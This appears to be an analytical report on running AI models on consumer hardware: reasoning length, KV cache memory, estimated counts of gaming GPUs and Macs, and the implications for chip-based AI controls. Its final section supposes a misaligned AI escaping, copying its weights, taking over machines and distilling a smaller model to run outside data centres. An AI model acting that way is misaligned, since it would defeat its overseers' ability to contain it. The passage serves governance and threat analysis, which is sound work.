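Reasoning beyond some length lowers accuracy. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) sampled 16 chains of reasoning per question from six models and repeatedly checked, along each chain, what answer the model would give if it stopped at that point. The models continued well past their most accurate point, and their final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the peak. Finding that point requires knowing the right answers, so a practical rule for stopping early would gain less.

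Longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, partly because models abandon answers that were already correct. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that such reversals are associated with long reasoning. Small errors also add up over more steps.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found the best reasoning length shrinks as models become more capable. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from theory, because a larger model can do more in each step and so needs fewer steps. The results of Laber and colleagues are compatible with this, since they measured how much models write when they are right, not how much would be best.

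A small model may therefore need more steps than a large one and be more likely to get each step wrong. Training affects how many steps it can manage. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that some model families did better with longer reasoning on hard problems, while others did best with short reasoning at every level of difficulty.

### How much recent progress depends on long outputs

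Epoch AI's data include several pairs of similar models with and without long reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5 32B rose from 47 to 62 per cent after distillation from R1. Phi-4 scored 57.5, and its reasoning version 68.9. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter models from June 2025 scored 51 without long reasoning and 64 with it. These gains of 11 to 15 points include the effect of extra training, so they are upper estimates of the gain from longer reasoning alone.

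By July 2025, the best single-card model in the data scored 74 per cent. The best one that didn't reason at length was still Phi-4, from December 2024, so all the progress on this test between those dates came from models that did. The short lag between frontier models and those that run on gaming cards therefore depends partly on people's willingness to wait longer for answers.

The densing law depends much less on long reasoning, because Xiao and colleagues measured base models that had not been trained to reason at length. Long reasoning is additional to the fall in parameters they found, and it offsets part of the saving in computation. Epoch AI estimates that the average output length of reasoning models grows fivefold a year. If a model needed a twelfth of the parameters but wrote five times as many tokens, the computation per answer would fall only 2.4-fold.

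### The cache grows with the answer

Epoch allows about 6.6 GiB for the KV cache at 8,000 tokens and 15 GiB at 20,000, which is more than recent models need. Based on the sizes Kim and colleagues give, Qwen3-32B's cache for 20,000 tokens takes 4.9 GiB at 16 bits, or about 2.4 GiB at the 8 bits Epoch assumes.

In small models the cache can still take up more memory than the weights. Qwen3-4B has 2.5 GiB of weights at 4 bits and needs 4.4 GiB of cache for 32,000 tokens. Sampling many long answers at once multiplies the cache. Sixteen answers of 30,000 tokens from Qwen3-8B need 66 GiB of cache, more than two RTX 5090s can hold.

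Besides quantizing the cache, programs can evict tokens, deleting the keys and values of those that seem least useful. Kim and colleagues found that eviction worked better than quantization for small models and about equally well for larger ones. Li (2026), in *Spend Bytes on Breadth*, found that keeping more tokens at low precision beat eviction alone in 17 of 18 settings. With the smallest cache, Qwen3-8B was still reasoning when it hit the length limit on 91 per cent of its attempts at AIME problems under eviction alone, and on 40 per cent under a method that combined eviction with quantization.

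Compression can also make answers longer. In *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026), an eviction method lengthened the average output of two models distilled from R1 by 39 and 79 per cent on MATH-500. For someone running one model at home, reading the weights takes most of the time, so the wait would grow by nearly as much.

### Measured speeds on gaming cards

Knoop and Holtmann measured speeds with prompts of up to about 64,000 tokens and four or eight requests at once. The table shows tokens per second for each request, which is their total divided by the number of requests. The models used 4-bit formats.

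| Model and card | 8,000-token prompt | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RTX 5090 | 51 | 29 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B, RTX 5070 Ti | 26 | 24 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B, RTX 5060 Ti | 14 | 13 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, RTX 5090 | 80 | – | 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B, RTX 5090 | 25 | – | 8 |

The slowdown for Qwen3-8B is larger than it looks because the tests ran four requests at once with the longest prompts and eight with the shortest. With 32,000-token prompts, the first word took 3.7 seconds to appear on the RTX 5090 and 46 seconds on the RTX 5070 Ti. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b needed two RTX 5090s and produced about 10 tokens per second for each request.

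These answers were at most 512 tokens long, so the figures mainly show the effect of long documents. *ReasonAlloc* (2026) measured long answers on an RTX 4090, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1. When each answer ran to 16,000 tokens, the card had room for only two at a time and produced 39.7 tokens per second in total. At that speed each answer takes about 13 minutes.

Limiting the cache to 1,024 tokens per answer let the card generate eight answers at once, at a combined 218.8 tokens per second. Total throughput rose 5.5-fold, but the speed of each answer rose only from about 20 to 27 tokens per second. The change therefore helps people who want many answers more than someone waiting for one.

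### When the saving is real

In the worked example, Qwen3-8B takes as long as Qwen3-32B if it writes about three times as many tokens, or about 6,000 to the larger model's 2,000. If it writes fewer, it saves both memory and time. If it writes more, it takes longer but still uses less memory, until its answer reaches about 93,000 tokens.

The saving is therefore real when the small model can answer an everyday question briefly, when a program can check many short attempts at a problem, and when the larger model doesn't fit in the card's memory. On a 16 GB card with a quarter of the RTX 5090's bandwidth, the small model would need at least five minutes to generate its 18,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model would be about 6 GB too large for that card, and streaming the missing part from a drive at 6 GB per second would take about a second per token, or 33 minutes for its much shorter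 answer.

When an agent has to finish one step before starting the next, a smaller model often saves memory only by making the task take longer. If each of 100 steps took 74 seconds instead of 22, the task would take about two hours instead of 37 minutes, and sampling several answers at once would not shorten the sequence. The extra time doesn't help if the problem is beyond the small model, as the longest sums were for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

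## What hardware people own: memory and numbers of consumer chips

About 7 million graphics processors in use probably have the 24 GB of memory suited to the best models that fit on one card, while about 180 million have at least 8 GB, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model. Some 12 million Macs could also run the larger models, though more slowly, and tens of millions of ordinary gaming PCs could run a mixture-of-experts model partly from system memory. All these figures are rough. A memory shortage is likely to limit the number of large-memory devices for at least another year.

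### Graphics memory in the Steam survey

Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, asks a sample of its users every month for details of their hardware. ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) gives the hardware shares for November and the changes since October. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) gives the shares for July.

| Graphics memory | July 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
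|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 25.3% | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 12.9% | 12.9% | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 25.9% | 26.4% | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 5.4% | 5.4% | 2.3% |

GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie. GeForce RTX 5070 wyprzedził kultowego RTX 3060* suggests that November's shift came from a change in how Valve sorts the data. ITHome attributes it to the spread of new mainstream cards, but that can't be right, because millions of people would have had to swap their cards for ones with less memory within a month.

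The earlier shares for 16 and 24 GB were probably too high. Valve admitted early in 2026 that it had recorded the memory of some cards wrongly, and it began counting the graphics chip with the most memory in each PC (Tom's Hardware, *Valve says it misreported VRAM capacity on some graphics cards*). Many PCs have a second graphics chip built into the main processor, which borrows system memory, often up to half of it, so a PC with 32 GB of system memory and an 8 GB card could have counted as a 16 GB machine. HotHardware also suspected a quirk in the survey, since older and cheaper cards dominate on Steam. As recently as August 2025, only 6.8 per cent of users had 16 GB, according to TechRadar (2026).

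The sample also changes from month to month, because people choose whether to take part. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) notes that the share of users whose language was Simplified Chinese rose by 7.4 percentage points in September and fell by 9.4 in October. In October, the share with an RTX 5070 also fell, from 5.9 to 3.6 per cent. The survey covers only gamers, so it misses office PCs and cards bought purely for AI.

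### From shares to numbers of cards

Turning these shares into numbers of devices takes four steps.

1. **Recent desktop cards.** TechPowerUp (2024), citing the market research firm Jon Peddie Research, gives shipments of 8.7 and 9.5 million cards for the first two quarters of 2024. Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) adds 8.1 million for the third. With an assumed 8.5 million for the fourth, the year comes to about 35 million. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, gives 44.8 million for 2025 and 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. The first two quarters of 2026 add about 24 million, which brings the total since the start of 2024 to 115 million.
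2. **Older desktop cards.** Many of these are still in use. The RTX 3060, which Nvidia released in 2021, is among the most common cards on Steam. The firm's forecasts of all cards in use have risen from 119 million at the end of 2028, in its 2024 report, to 152 million a year later in Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, and 193 million at the end of 2030 in Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. A reasonable figure for today is 150 million, with a range of 120 to 190 million.
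3. **Laptops.** Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* (2026) estimates that manufacturers sold about 20 million separate graphics processors for PCs in the second quarter of 2026. Desktop cards made up 12.5 million of these, so laptops had about 7.5 million. If the same ratio holds for older machines, the total in use is 240 million, with a range of 190 to 300 million.
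4. **Memory.** Multiplying by the November shares gives the number with each amount of memory.

ITHome gives no share for cards with 32 GB of memory. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's only gaming card with that much, went on sale in January 2025, and manufacturers have shipped about 80 million desktop cards since then. If 1 to 2 per cent of those were RTX 5090s, manufacturers have shipped 0.8 to 1.6 million of them.

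| Graphics memory | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or more | 180 million | 140–235 million |
| 12 GB or more | 100 million | 75–135 million |
| 16 GB or more | 50 million | 40–95 million |
| 24 GB or more | 7 million | 5–17 million |
| 32 GB | 1 million | 0.8–1.6 million |

Except in the last row, the upper ends assume 300 million graphics processors and the higher of the July and October shares. Steam's sample includes PCs with no separate graphics processor, which lowers the shares. This error is partly offset because people who don't play games probably have older cards with less memory than Steam users do.

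The base of 240 million could also be wrong. Peddie (2025), in *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter*, forecasts 2,995 million PC graphics processors of all kinds by 2029, with separate ones in a quarter of PCs, which implies about 600 million separate processors. That seems too high for working machines, because reaching it would take nearly eight years of sales at the high rate of mid-2026, even if nobody threw any away.

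### Macs, laptops, phones and embedded boards

Estimates for other devices are less reliable because manufacturers rarely publish how many they sell with each amount of memory. The figures below depend on assumptions and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

**Macs.** In Apple's own chips, the processor and graphics unit share one pool of memory, and about three-quarters of it is normally available to a model. Apple began selling Macs with these chips in late 2020. If it has sold 20 to 25 million a year, about 120 million would still be in use. Apple doubled the usual starting memory from 8 to 16 GB in late 2024, so most of the 45 million or so sold since then have at least 16 GB. If a quarter of the older ones do too, about 65 million Macs have at least 16 GB. If a tenth of the 120 million have at least 32 GB and a fiftieth have at least 64 GB, that would be about 12 million and 2 million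 Macs, respectively.

**Other desktops with shared memory.** Nvidia's DGX Spark and PCs with AMD's Strix Halo chips have up to 128 GB of shared memory. They have been on sale only since 2025 and are expensive. Jon Peddie Research's counts imply that about 17 million desktop processors ship each quarter. If 1 per cent of those went into such machines, about 1 million would have sold in six quarters.

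**Laptops with neural processors.** Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, counts 61.4 million PC processors in the third quarter of 2026. Of these, 17.4 million were for desktops, which leaves 44 million for laptops. At that rate, manufacturers would have sold about 310 million laptops since the start of 2025. If a third to a half of those laptops have a neural processor, that makes 100 to 150 million.

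**Phones.** Manufacturers sell about 1.2 billion smartphones a year. Of those sold in the past three years, perhaps 40 per cent (1.4 billion) have at least 8 GB of memory and 12 per cent (about 400 million) have at least 12 GB.

Nvidia's Jetson embedded boards run AI in robots and cameras and have 4 to 128 GB of memory. A few million are probably in use, mostly with too little memory to run anything larger than small models.

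### Why advertised operations per second say little

Manufacturers advertise AI chips in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Microsoft requires 40 TOPS for laptops with its Copilot+ label. In theory, that is enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to generate 2,500 tokens per second. But typical laptop memory has a bandwidth of about 100 GB per second, which limits the model to 23 tokens per second with 4-bit weights.

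Two chips with the same TOPS can therefore run a model at very different speeds. Apple advertises 38 TOPS for the neural engine in both the M4 and the M4 Max, but the M4 can read 120 GB of memory per second and the fastest M4 Max can read 546 GB. Those rates limit a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits to 8 tokens per second on the M4 and 37 on the M4 Max. The model doesn't fit on a machine with only 16 GB of memory.

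TOPS figures aren't comparable between manufacturers. Nvidia's figures for its newest gaming cards count 4-bit operations and assume 2:4 pruning, which few people use, while laptop figures normally count 8-bit operations. Computing power still matters for long prompts.

### What fits on which device

The speeds in this table are measured where earlier sections gave measurements, and otherwise estimated at about three-quarters of the limit set by memory bandwidth. Each row counts devices with at least the stated amount of memory, so rows for the same type of device overlap. Some laptops also appear among the graphics cards.

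| Device and memory | Parameters that fit at 4 bits | Tokens per second | Devices in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 8 GB | 4 billion | 20 | 1.4 billion |
| Phone, 12 GB | 8 billion | 12 | 400 million |
| Jetson board, 8 GB | 4 billion | 20–30 | A few million |
| Laptop with neural processor, 16 GB | 8 billion | 17 | 100–150 million |
| Graphics card, 8 GB | 8 billion | 50–80 | 180 million |
| Graphics card, 16 GB | 20 billion | 30–60 | 50 million |
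| Graphics card, 24 GB | 27 billion | 50 | 7 million |
| Graphics card, 32 GB | 40 billion | 60 | 1 million |
| Mac, 16 GB | 14 billion | 12 | 65 million |
| Mac, 32 GB | 27 billion | 6–28 | 12 million |
| Mac, 64 GB | 70 billion | 5–12 | 2 million |
| Other desktop, 128 GB | 118 billion (8.5 billion active) | 13–14 | 1 million |

About 20 million devices can therefore hold a dense 27-billion-parameter model in fast or shared memory. Most of them are Macs, which generate text more slowly than a 24 GB graphics card and take much longer to process a long prompt.

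Two smaller cards can replace one large one. Knoop and Holtmann ran models on pairs of 16 GB cards by splitting each weight matrix between them, so both cards worked on every layer at once. This lets many more people run a 27-billion-parameter model, provided they buy a second card and their PC has room for it.

Offloading experts to system memory extends the range much further. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was about 10 months behind the frontier when it came out, takes up about 19 GB at 4 bits, so a gaming PC with 32 GB of system memory can run it with offloading. Generating each token requires reading only about 1.6 GB of weights, so even ordinary system memory should allow 20 to 40 tokens per second, though long prompts would still be slow. ITHome reports that 37 per cent of Steam users have 32 GB of system memory. If the same share applies to all 240 million gaming PCs, about 90 million machines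 have that much.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Data centres now take so much of the world's memory production that consumer devices have become more expensive. By early 2026, the price of system memory had more than doubled within months, according to 3DTested, and the memory maker Micron was closing its consumer brand, Crucial, to focus on business customers.

People at first responded by buying early. *Desktop GPU Shipments Surge To 4-Year High* (Lilly, 2026) reports that desktop card shipments reached 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, the most in four years. They fell by 9.9 per cent in the third quarter, when they normally rise by 13.6 per cent. Peddie blames the fall on higher prices and the earlier rush. In its second-quarter report, his firm expected shipments to fall by 2.5 per cent a year until 2030. By the end of November, it expected a fall of 9.1 per cent a year,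 to 33.6 million cards in 2028.

The shortage may also end the steady growth in memory per card. Peddie's *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (2026) says manufacturers may keep memory sizes the same for longer, change their mix of products or raise prices. UNIAN's *Steam показал среднестатистический компьютер ПК-геймера в 2026 году* (2026) says Nvidia was cutting production of 16 GB cards and had cancelled its planned RTX 50 Super series. System memory seems to have stopped growing. The share of Steam users with 32 GB was 39.1 per cent early in the year and 37.4 per cent in November, though that difference is smaller than some of the survey's monthly swings.

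Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by several years. UNIAN's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026) reports that the financial company BNK expects memory prices to fall sharply in mid-2027. Earlier forecasts put the end in 2028 at the soonest, and the memory maker SK hynix spoke of 2030. Even after prices fall, most people will take years to replace their machines.

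Better compression can bring a model to far more people than new card sales can over the same period. PrismML's 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B fits comfortably on a 12 GB card, so about 100 million existing graphics processors can hold it, compared with 7 million for an ordinary 4-bit version. If 3 per cent of new desktop cards had at least 24 GB, sales would add only about a million of those cards a year.

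### Consumer chips and data-centre chips in total

All the gaming hardware in the world has less computing power than the AI chips in data centres. Such comparisons often use the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The most common gaming cards have roughly 5 to 12 per cent of an H100's power at 16 bits, and older cards and laptops have less. At an average of 5 per cent, 240 million graphics processors add up to about 12 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of about 6 to 24 million. A billion recent phones, at 4 trillion operations per second each, would add another 4 million.

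For data centres, the stock can be estimated from recent sales. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 1.257-fold a quarter. If growth had always been that fast,

all chips sold so far = latest quarter's sales ÷ (1 − 1/1.257) = 4.9 × latest quarter's sales

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google AI chips, called TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Peddie puts shipments of data-centre graphics processors at 3.75 million. If these average one to two H100-equivalents each, the quarter's total was about 6 to 9.5 million H100-equivalents, and the stock is about 28 to 46 million, or two to four times the central estimate for gaming hardware. The stock estimate leaves out other AI chips, such as Amazon's, and includes any chips no longer in use.

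Gaming processors and data centres are closer in total memory. The average gaming processor has nearly 10 GB, or about 2.3 billion GB across all of them. At 80 GB for each H100-equivalent, data centres have roughly 2.2 to 3.7 billion GB. But gaming memory is split into small amounts across machines linked only by home internet connections, so it can't run one enormous model at a useful speed. Most gaming chips are also idle for much of the day, while data centres serve many users at once.

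The gap in computing power between consumer hardware and data centres is widening quickly. Even if each of the roughly 20 million consumer graphics processors sold in the second quarter had a tenth of an H100's power, they would have added only 2 million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter, shipments of separate graphics processors for PCs were 11 per cent lower than a year earlier. Data centres are also getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold.

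## What the trend implies for limiting AI by controlling chips

Chips are the part of AI that governments can most easily control, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But if the hardware needed for a given level of capability keeps shrinking, AI at that level will eventually run on devices that nobody can count or recall. On current trends, chip controls are unlikely to keep a capability off consumer hardware for more than a few years. They can still limit who trains the strongest new models and how many copies anyone can run.

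### Why falling requirements weaken chip controls

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains the problem from the viewpoint of people who want strong controls. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The paper examines a plan in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres.

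Limiting AI by controlling chips works only if training a dangerous model takes a large cluster of chips, and if every model trained with less computation than the limit is safe. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and controls would probably fail once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

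A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Inspectors also cannot confirm that a model's owners have deleted every copy, since the weights of the largest open models take up about 1 TB, which fits on one drive. Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing one afterward would mean monitoring even very small groups of chips.

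In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), who works at the research organisation RAND, makes a similar case about more ordinary harms. Puri estimated how much computing power models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns based on real ones. Ten V100s, an old type of Nvidia data-centre chip, would be more than enough for any of the campaigns, and they cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. The estimate assumes models of this size are good enough for the work, which Puri accepts is not fully proven.

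Limits on training also do not cover some ways of making a model more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three: letting a finished model reason for longer, distilling a stronger model, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used for pre-training.

### From 1 trillion parameters to 40 billion

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model with 1 trillion parameters. A 32 GB gaming card holds about 40 billion at 4 bits each, so the number of parameters needed has to fall 25-fold:

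time = log₂(1,000 ÷ 40) × halving time = 4.64 × halving time

With the densing law's halving time of 3.5 months, this takes about 16 months. If the requirement halves only once a year, it takes about 4.6 years. The table gives the same calculation for smaller devices.

| Device | Parameters that fit | Devices in use | Halving every 3.5 months | Halving every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB graphics card | 40 billion | 1 million | 16 months | 4.6 years |
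| 24 GB graphics card | 27 billion | 7 million | 18 months | 5.2 years |
| 8 GB graphics card | 8 billion | 180 million | 24 months | 7.0 years |

At the faster rate, it takes only another eight months to get from about a million devices to 180 million. These dates depend on several assumptions:

- The capability starts at 1 trillion parameters. Starting at 5 trillion would add 8 months at the faster rate and 2.3 years at the slower one.
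- The requirement falls steadily, and does so for this particular capability. The densing law describes the best small models on five old benchmarks. Puri found a similar rate in data on more than 5,000 open models, where the size needed to average 35 per cent on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. But some of the tests were the same, and none of them measured dangerous abilities.
- A model that matches the score can also do the work. Small models seem to be further behind on long tasks than on short questions.
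- Storing the weights in 4 bits does little damage, and the KV cache leaves enough room for them.
- Somebody trains the small model and lets others have it. Most good small models so far have learned from larger ones, so this also assumes that a suitable teacher exists.
- The task doesn't require the model to remember large numbers of obscure facts.

If the last assumption is wrong and the model can't look facts up, the calculation gives no date. Bojie Li found in tests no clear fall in the number of parameters needed to recall obscure facts. At the fastest rate his margin of error allows, a 25-fold fall would take about five and a half years, but the true rate could be zero.

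Storage is also fixed at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so 40 billion parameters can hold only about 80 billion bits. But that is more than five times Allen-Zhu and Li's guess for English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. The main reason there is no date is therefore that there is no trend to extrapolate, and letting the model look up facts would remove much of the problem.

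The 67-fold fall in size from GPT-4 to Gemma 2 27B took about a year, faster than the 21 months the formula predicts at 3.5 months per halving. But the 67-fold figure depends on GPT-4's unconfirmed size, and a single example can be far from the average.

### Forecasts for consumer devices

In *The Desktop Frontier*, presented at a conference in mid-2026, Osman (2026) predicted that a model equivalent to GLM-5.2 would run on one 32 GB RTX 5090 within about 18 months, or by late 2027, and called this estimate conservative. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so an equivalent model would need 18.6 times fewer to fit on the card, a reduction of 4.2 halvings. At the rate given by the densing law, this would take about 15 months from GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, until September 2027. If the parameter count halved once a year, it would take until the second half of 2030.

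The forecast is therefore close to a simple extrapolation of the densing law. It will be hard to check, because Osman didn't say which test should decide whether the two models are equivalent. The written version of his talk shows why this choice matters. He said Qwen3.6-27B beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is almost 15 times larger, but according to the accompanying notes, the larger model still does better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. Osman also has an interest in the trend continuing, because he founded a company that helps people run models on their own hardware.

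Pateder considers a harder target in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, forecasting when an open model that runs on an ordinary laptop will match Claude Fable 5, one of the leading models of mid-2026. His forecasts are for equal benchmark scores, and he expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months. He assumes that laptops don't improve, which makes the forecasts more cautious, and that open-weight models of any size are about four months behind the frontier. Neither forecast is specifically about dangerous abilities.

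### Efficiency also helps the largest developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, including for the companies with the most chips. The paper adapts both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data instead of computation.

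In their model, performance depends on how much an organisation spends on training and on how efficiently it turns that money into performance. If efficiency improves equally for everyone, the organisation with the largest budget stays ahead. It is therefore likely to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. How long others take to catch up depends on their budgets:

delay in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

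If the hardware needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a company with a hundredth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's current level in 4.2 years, and an individual with a hundred-thousandth would reach it in 10.5 years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, they would take 1.1 and 2.8 years. The leader would also have advanced by then. If budgets stayed the same, it could still train with 100 times as much computation as the company and 100,000 times as much as the individual. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than anyone else, which widens the gap.

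Pilz and colleagues argue that this gives defenders an opportunity. The leaders can test their models for dangerous abilities, warn governments, and use the stronger models to find security flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Governments can meanwhile restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA. Pilz and colleagues therefore think it is worth overseeing the largest data centres even though capabilities spread.

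The delay in the formula applies only to people who train their own models. Anyone can run a model as soon as its developer releases the weights. The best models that run on a single card trail the frontier by about 10 months, not several years, because companies with large data centres train them and give them away.

The leaders' advantage could also shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that extra computation brings diminishing returns, so models with much smaller computing budgets may end up nearly as good as the best. Suppose a hundredfold increase in computation halves a model's avoidable loss. If a small developer's model has an avoidable loss of 0.4, a leader's model with a hundred times the computation has an avoidable loss of 0.2. After both get a hundredfold increase, their avoidable losses are 0.2 and 0.1, so the gap has halved even though the leader still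 has a hundred times as much computation.

The gap in loss between models can shrink without the gap in their abilities shrinking. Pilz and colleagues note that some abilities appear suddenly once a model is good enough, and that a small advantage can be decisive in a contest such as financial trading. But they also describe tasks with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where further improvement brings little benefit and other developers catch up with the leader.

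### What chip controls can still limit

Training frontier models still takes enormous numbers of chips, so chip controls can affect who trains them. Anthropic claims that a shortage of computing power limits Chinese developers' ability to keep up, and that they have stayed close by using loopholes in US export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic competes with these developers, so its claim needs independent support. If the claim is right, chip controls work better when governments also close the loopholes and stop the distillation.

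Chip controls also limit how many copies of a finished model its owner can run, and how fast they run. Pilz and colleagues point out that the owner's stock of chips determines the number of copies. A developer with a large data centre could use far more copies for defence than an attacker with a few gaming cards, even if their models were equally good.

Chip controls are less likely to stop the efficiency gains themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on computation would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. It recommends combining such limits with other measures, including new laws.

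### Lowering the thresholds

One response to falling requirements is to lower the limits to match. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so few people could secretly reach the banned level with a smaller group.

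Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, so the chip limit would have to fall just as fast. Starting from 16 H100s, it would be 5.3 after one year, 0.6 after three, and about a fifteenth of an H100 after five, which is within the range of common gaming cards. According to the draft, clusters of fewer than 100 H100s are already likely to be difficult to find, and monitoring consumer computers is probably infeasible and morally undesirable. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also expresses the hope that such computers can be exempt, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous activities come to need very little computing power.

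The main objection to lower limits is that they would affect many harmless users. Puri measured the computing power needed for common business and research tasks, including transcribing calls, predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems. Each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also disrupt ordinary work. This objection is weaker for dangers that arise only with much larger models.

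### Protecting weights and teacher outputs

Governments could instead require developers to guard the weights of their strongest models against theft and to make the models harder to distill. Theft matters because running a stolen model costs much less than training one. Thompson argues in the slides *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that security is crucial if only large models are capable, but that if small models are capable too, the technology spreads widely, including to criminals.

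Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, greatly reduces the compute needed to teach the small model to reason. Protecting those outputs could therefore slow the development of small models. Companies can limit how much text one customer collects, hide a model's full reasoning and look for networks of fake accounts.

The main objection is that these measures protect only models that developers want to keep private. Other companies release strong open-weight models, and anyone can train other models on their outputs. A company that sells access to a private model also has to show customers its answers, so a determined rival can collect some of them. Security might therefore delay the spread of a capability by months, but a longer delay would also require developers to stop releasing the weights of models that have it.

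### Restricting research into efficiency

MIRI's draft is also meant to slow the fall in hardware requirements. It would restrict research into more efficient AI chips, training across scattered computers, and methods that greatly reduce the computation needed to develop general-purpose AI. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking their job changes and placing auditors in some organisations.

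The draft describes such restrictions as controversial and normally a bad idea, but argues that the treaty would fail without them. It cites an estimate that the transformer design alone cut training requirements 7.2-fold. A similar discovery while the treaty is in force could make its limits obsolete with little warning.

The main objection is that governments can't easily verify what people are thinking about or testing on small computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let foreign inspectors into secret research programmes. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring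 human researchers will be much less useful.

It is also unclear how much of the research described in earlier sections the treaty would cover. Its list of restricted topics focuses on training and chips and doesn't mention quantization or pruning. But the accompanying notes mention better algorithms for running models, so officials would have to decide which methods make a model more capable and which only make it smaller.

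### A misaligned AI without a data centre

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If such a system escaped, governments might try to stop it by shutting it out of data centres. Whether that would work depends partly on what it could do with ordinary hardware.

The evidence suggests that one copy of a large model could keep running, though perhaps slowly. A 128 GB Mac ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at 1.7 tokens per second. At that speed, a programming task of 249,000 tokens takes about 41 hours. A few linked Mac Studios can hold a model nearly as large entirely in memory. A misaligned system of similar size could run on the same kinds of machines if it could copy its weights and either get someone to run them or take over suitable machines.

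The system would run faster if it were smaller, but a model can't shrink itself 25-fold through quantization. It would have to train a smaller student model, which would be much faster with a data centre. At 1.7 tokens per second, writing the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 would take 75 years, if each had 5,000 tokens. A data centre running many copies of the system could write them in days. Training the student on them would be quicker. By Scher and colleagues' figures, it would take about half a day on 16 H100s, or three months on a gaming card with a tenth of an H100's computing power, if the card had enough memory. The system could save time by using existing text, but a student trained on other models' answers might not share its goals.

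If the misaligned system were small, it could run at full speed on any of about 7 million graphics cards with at least 24 GB of memory. Models of that size trail the frontier, so defenders would have stronger ones. But Pilz and colleagues warn that defenders may be unable to rely on their stronger models if those are also hard to control. Careful developers might also have slowed down to work on safety, which would reduce their lead.

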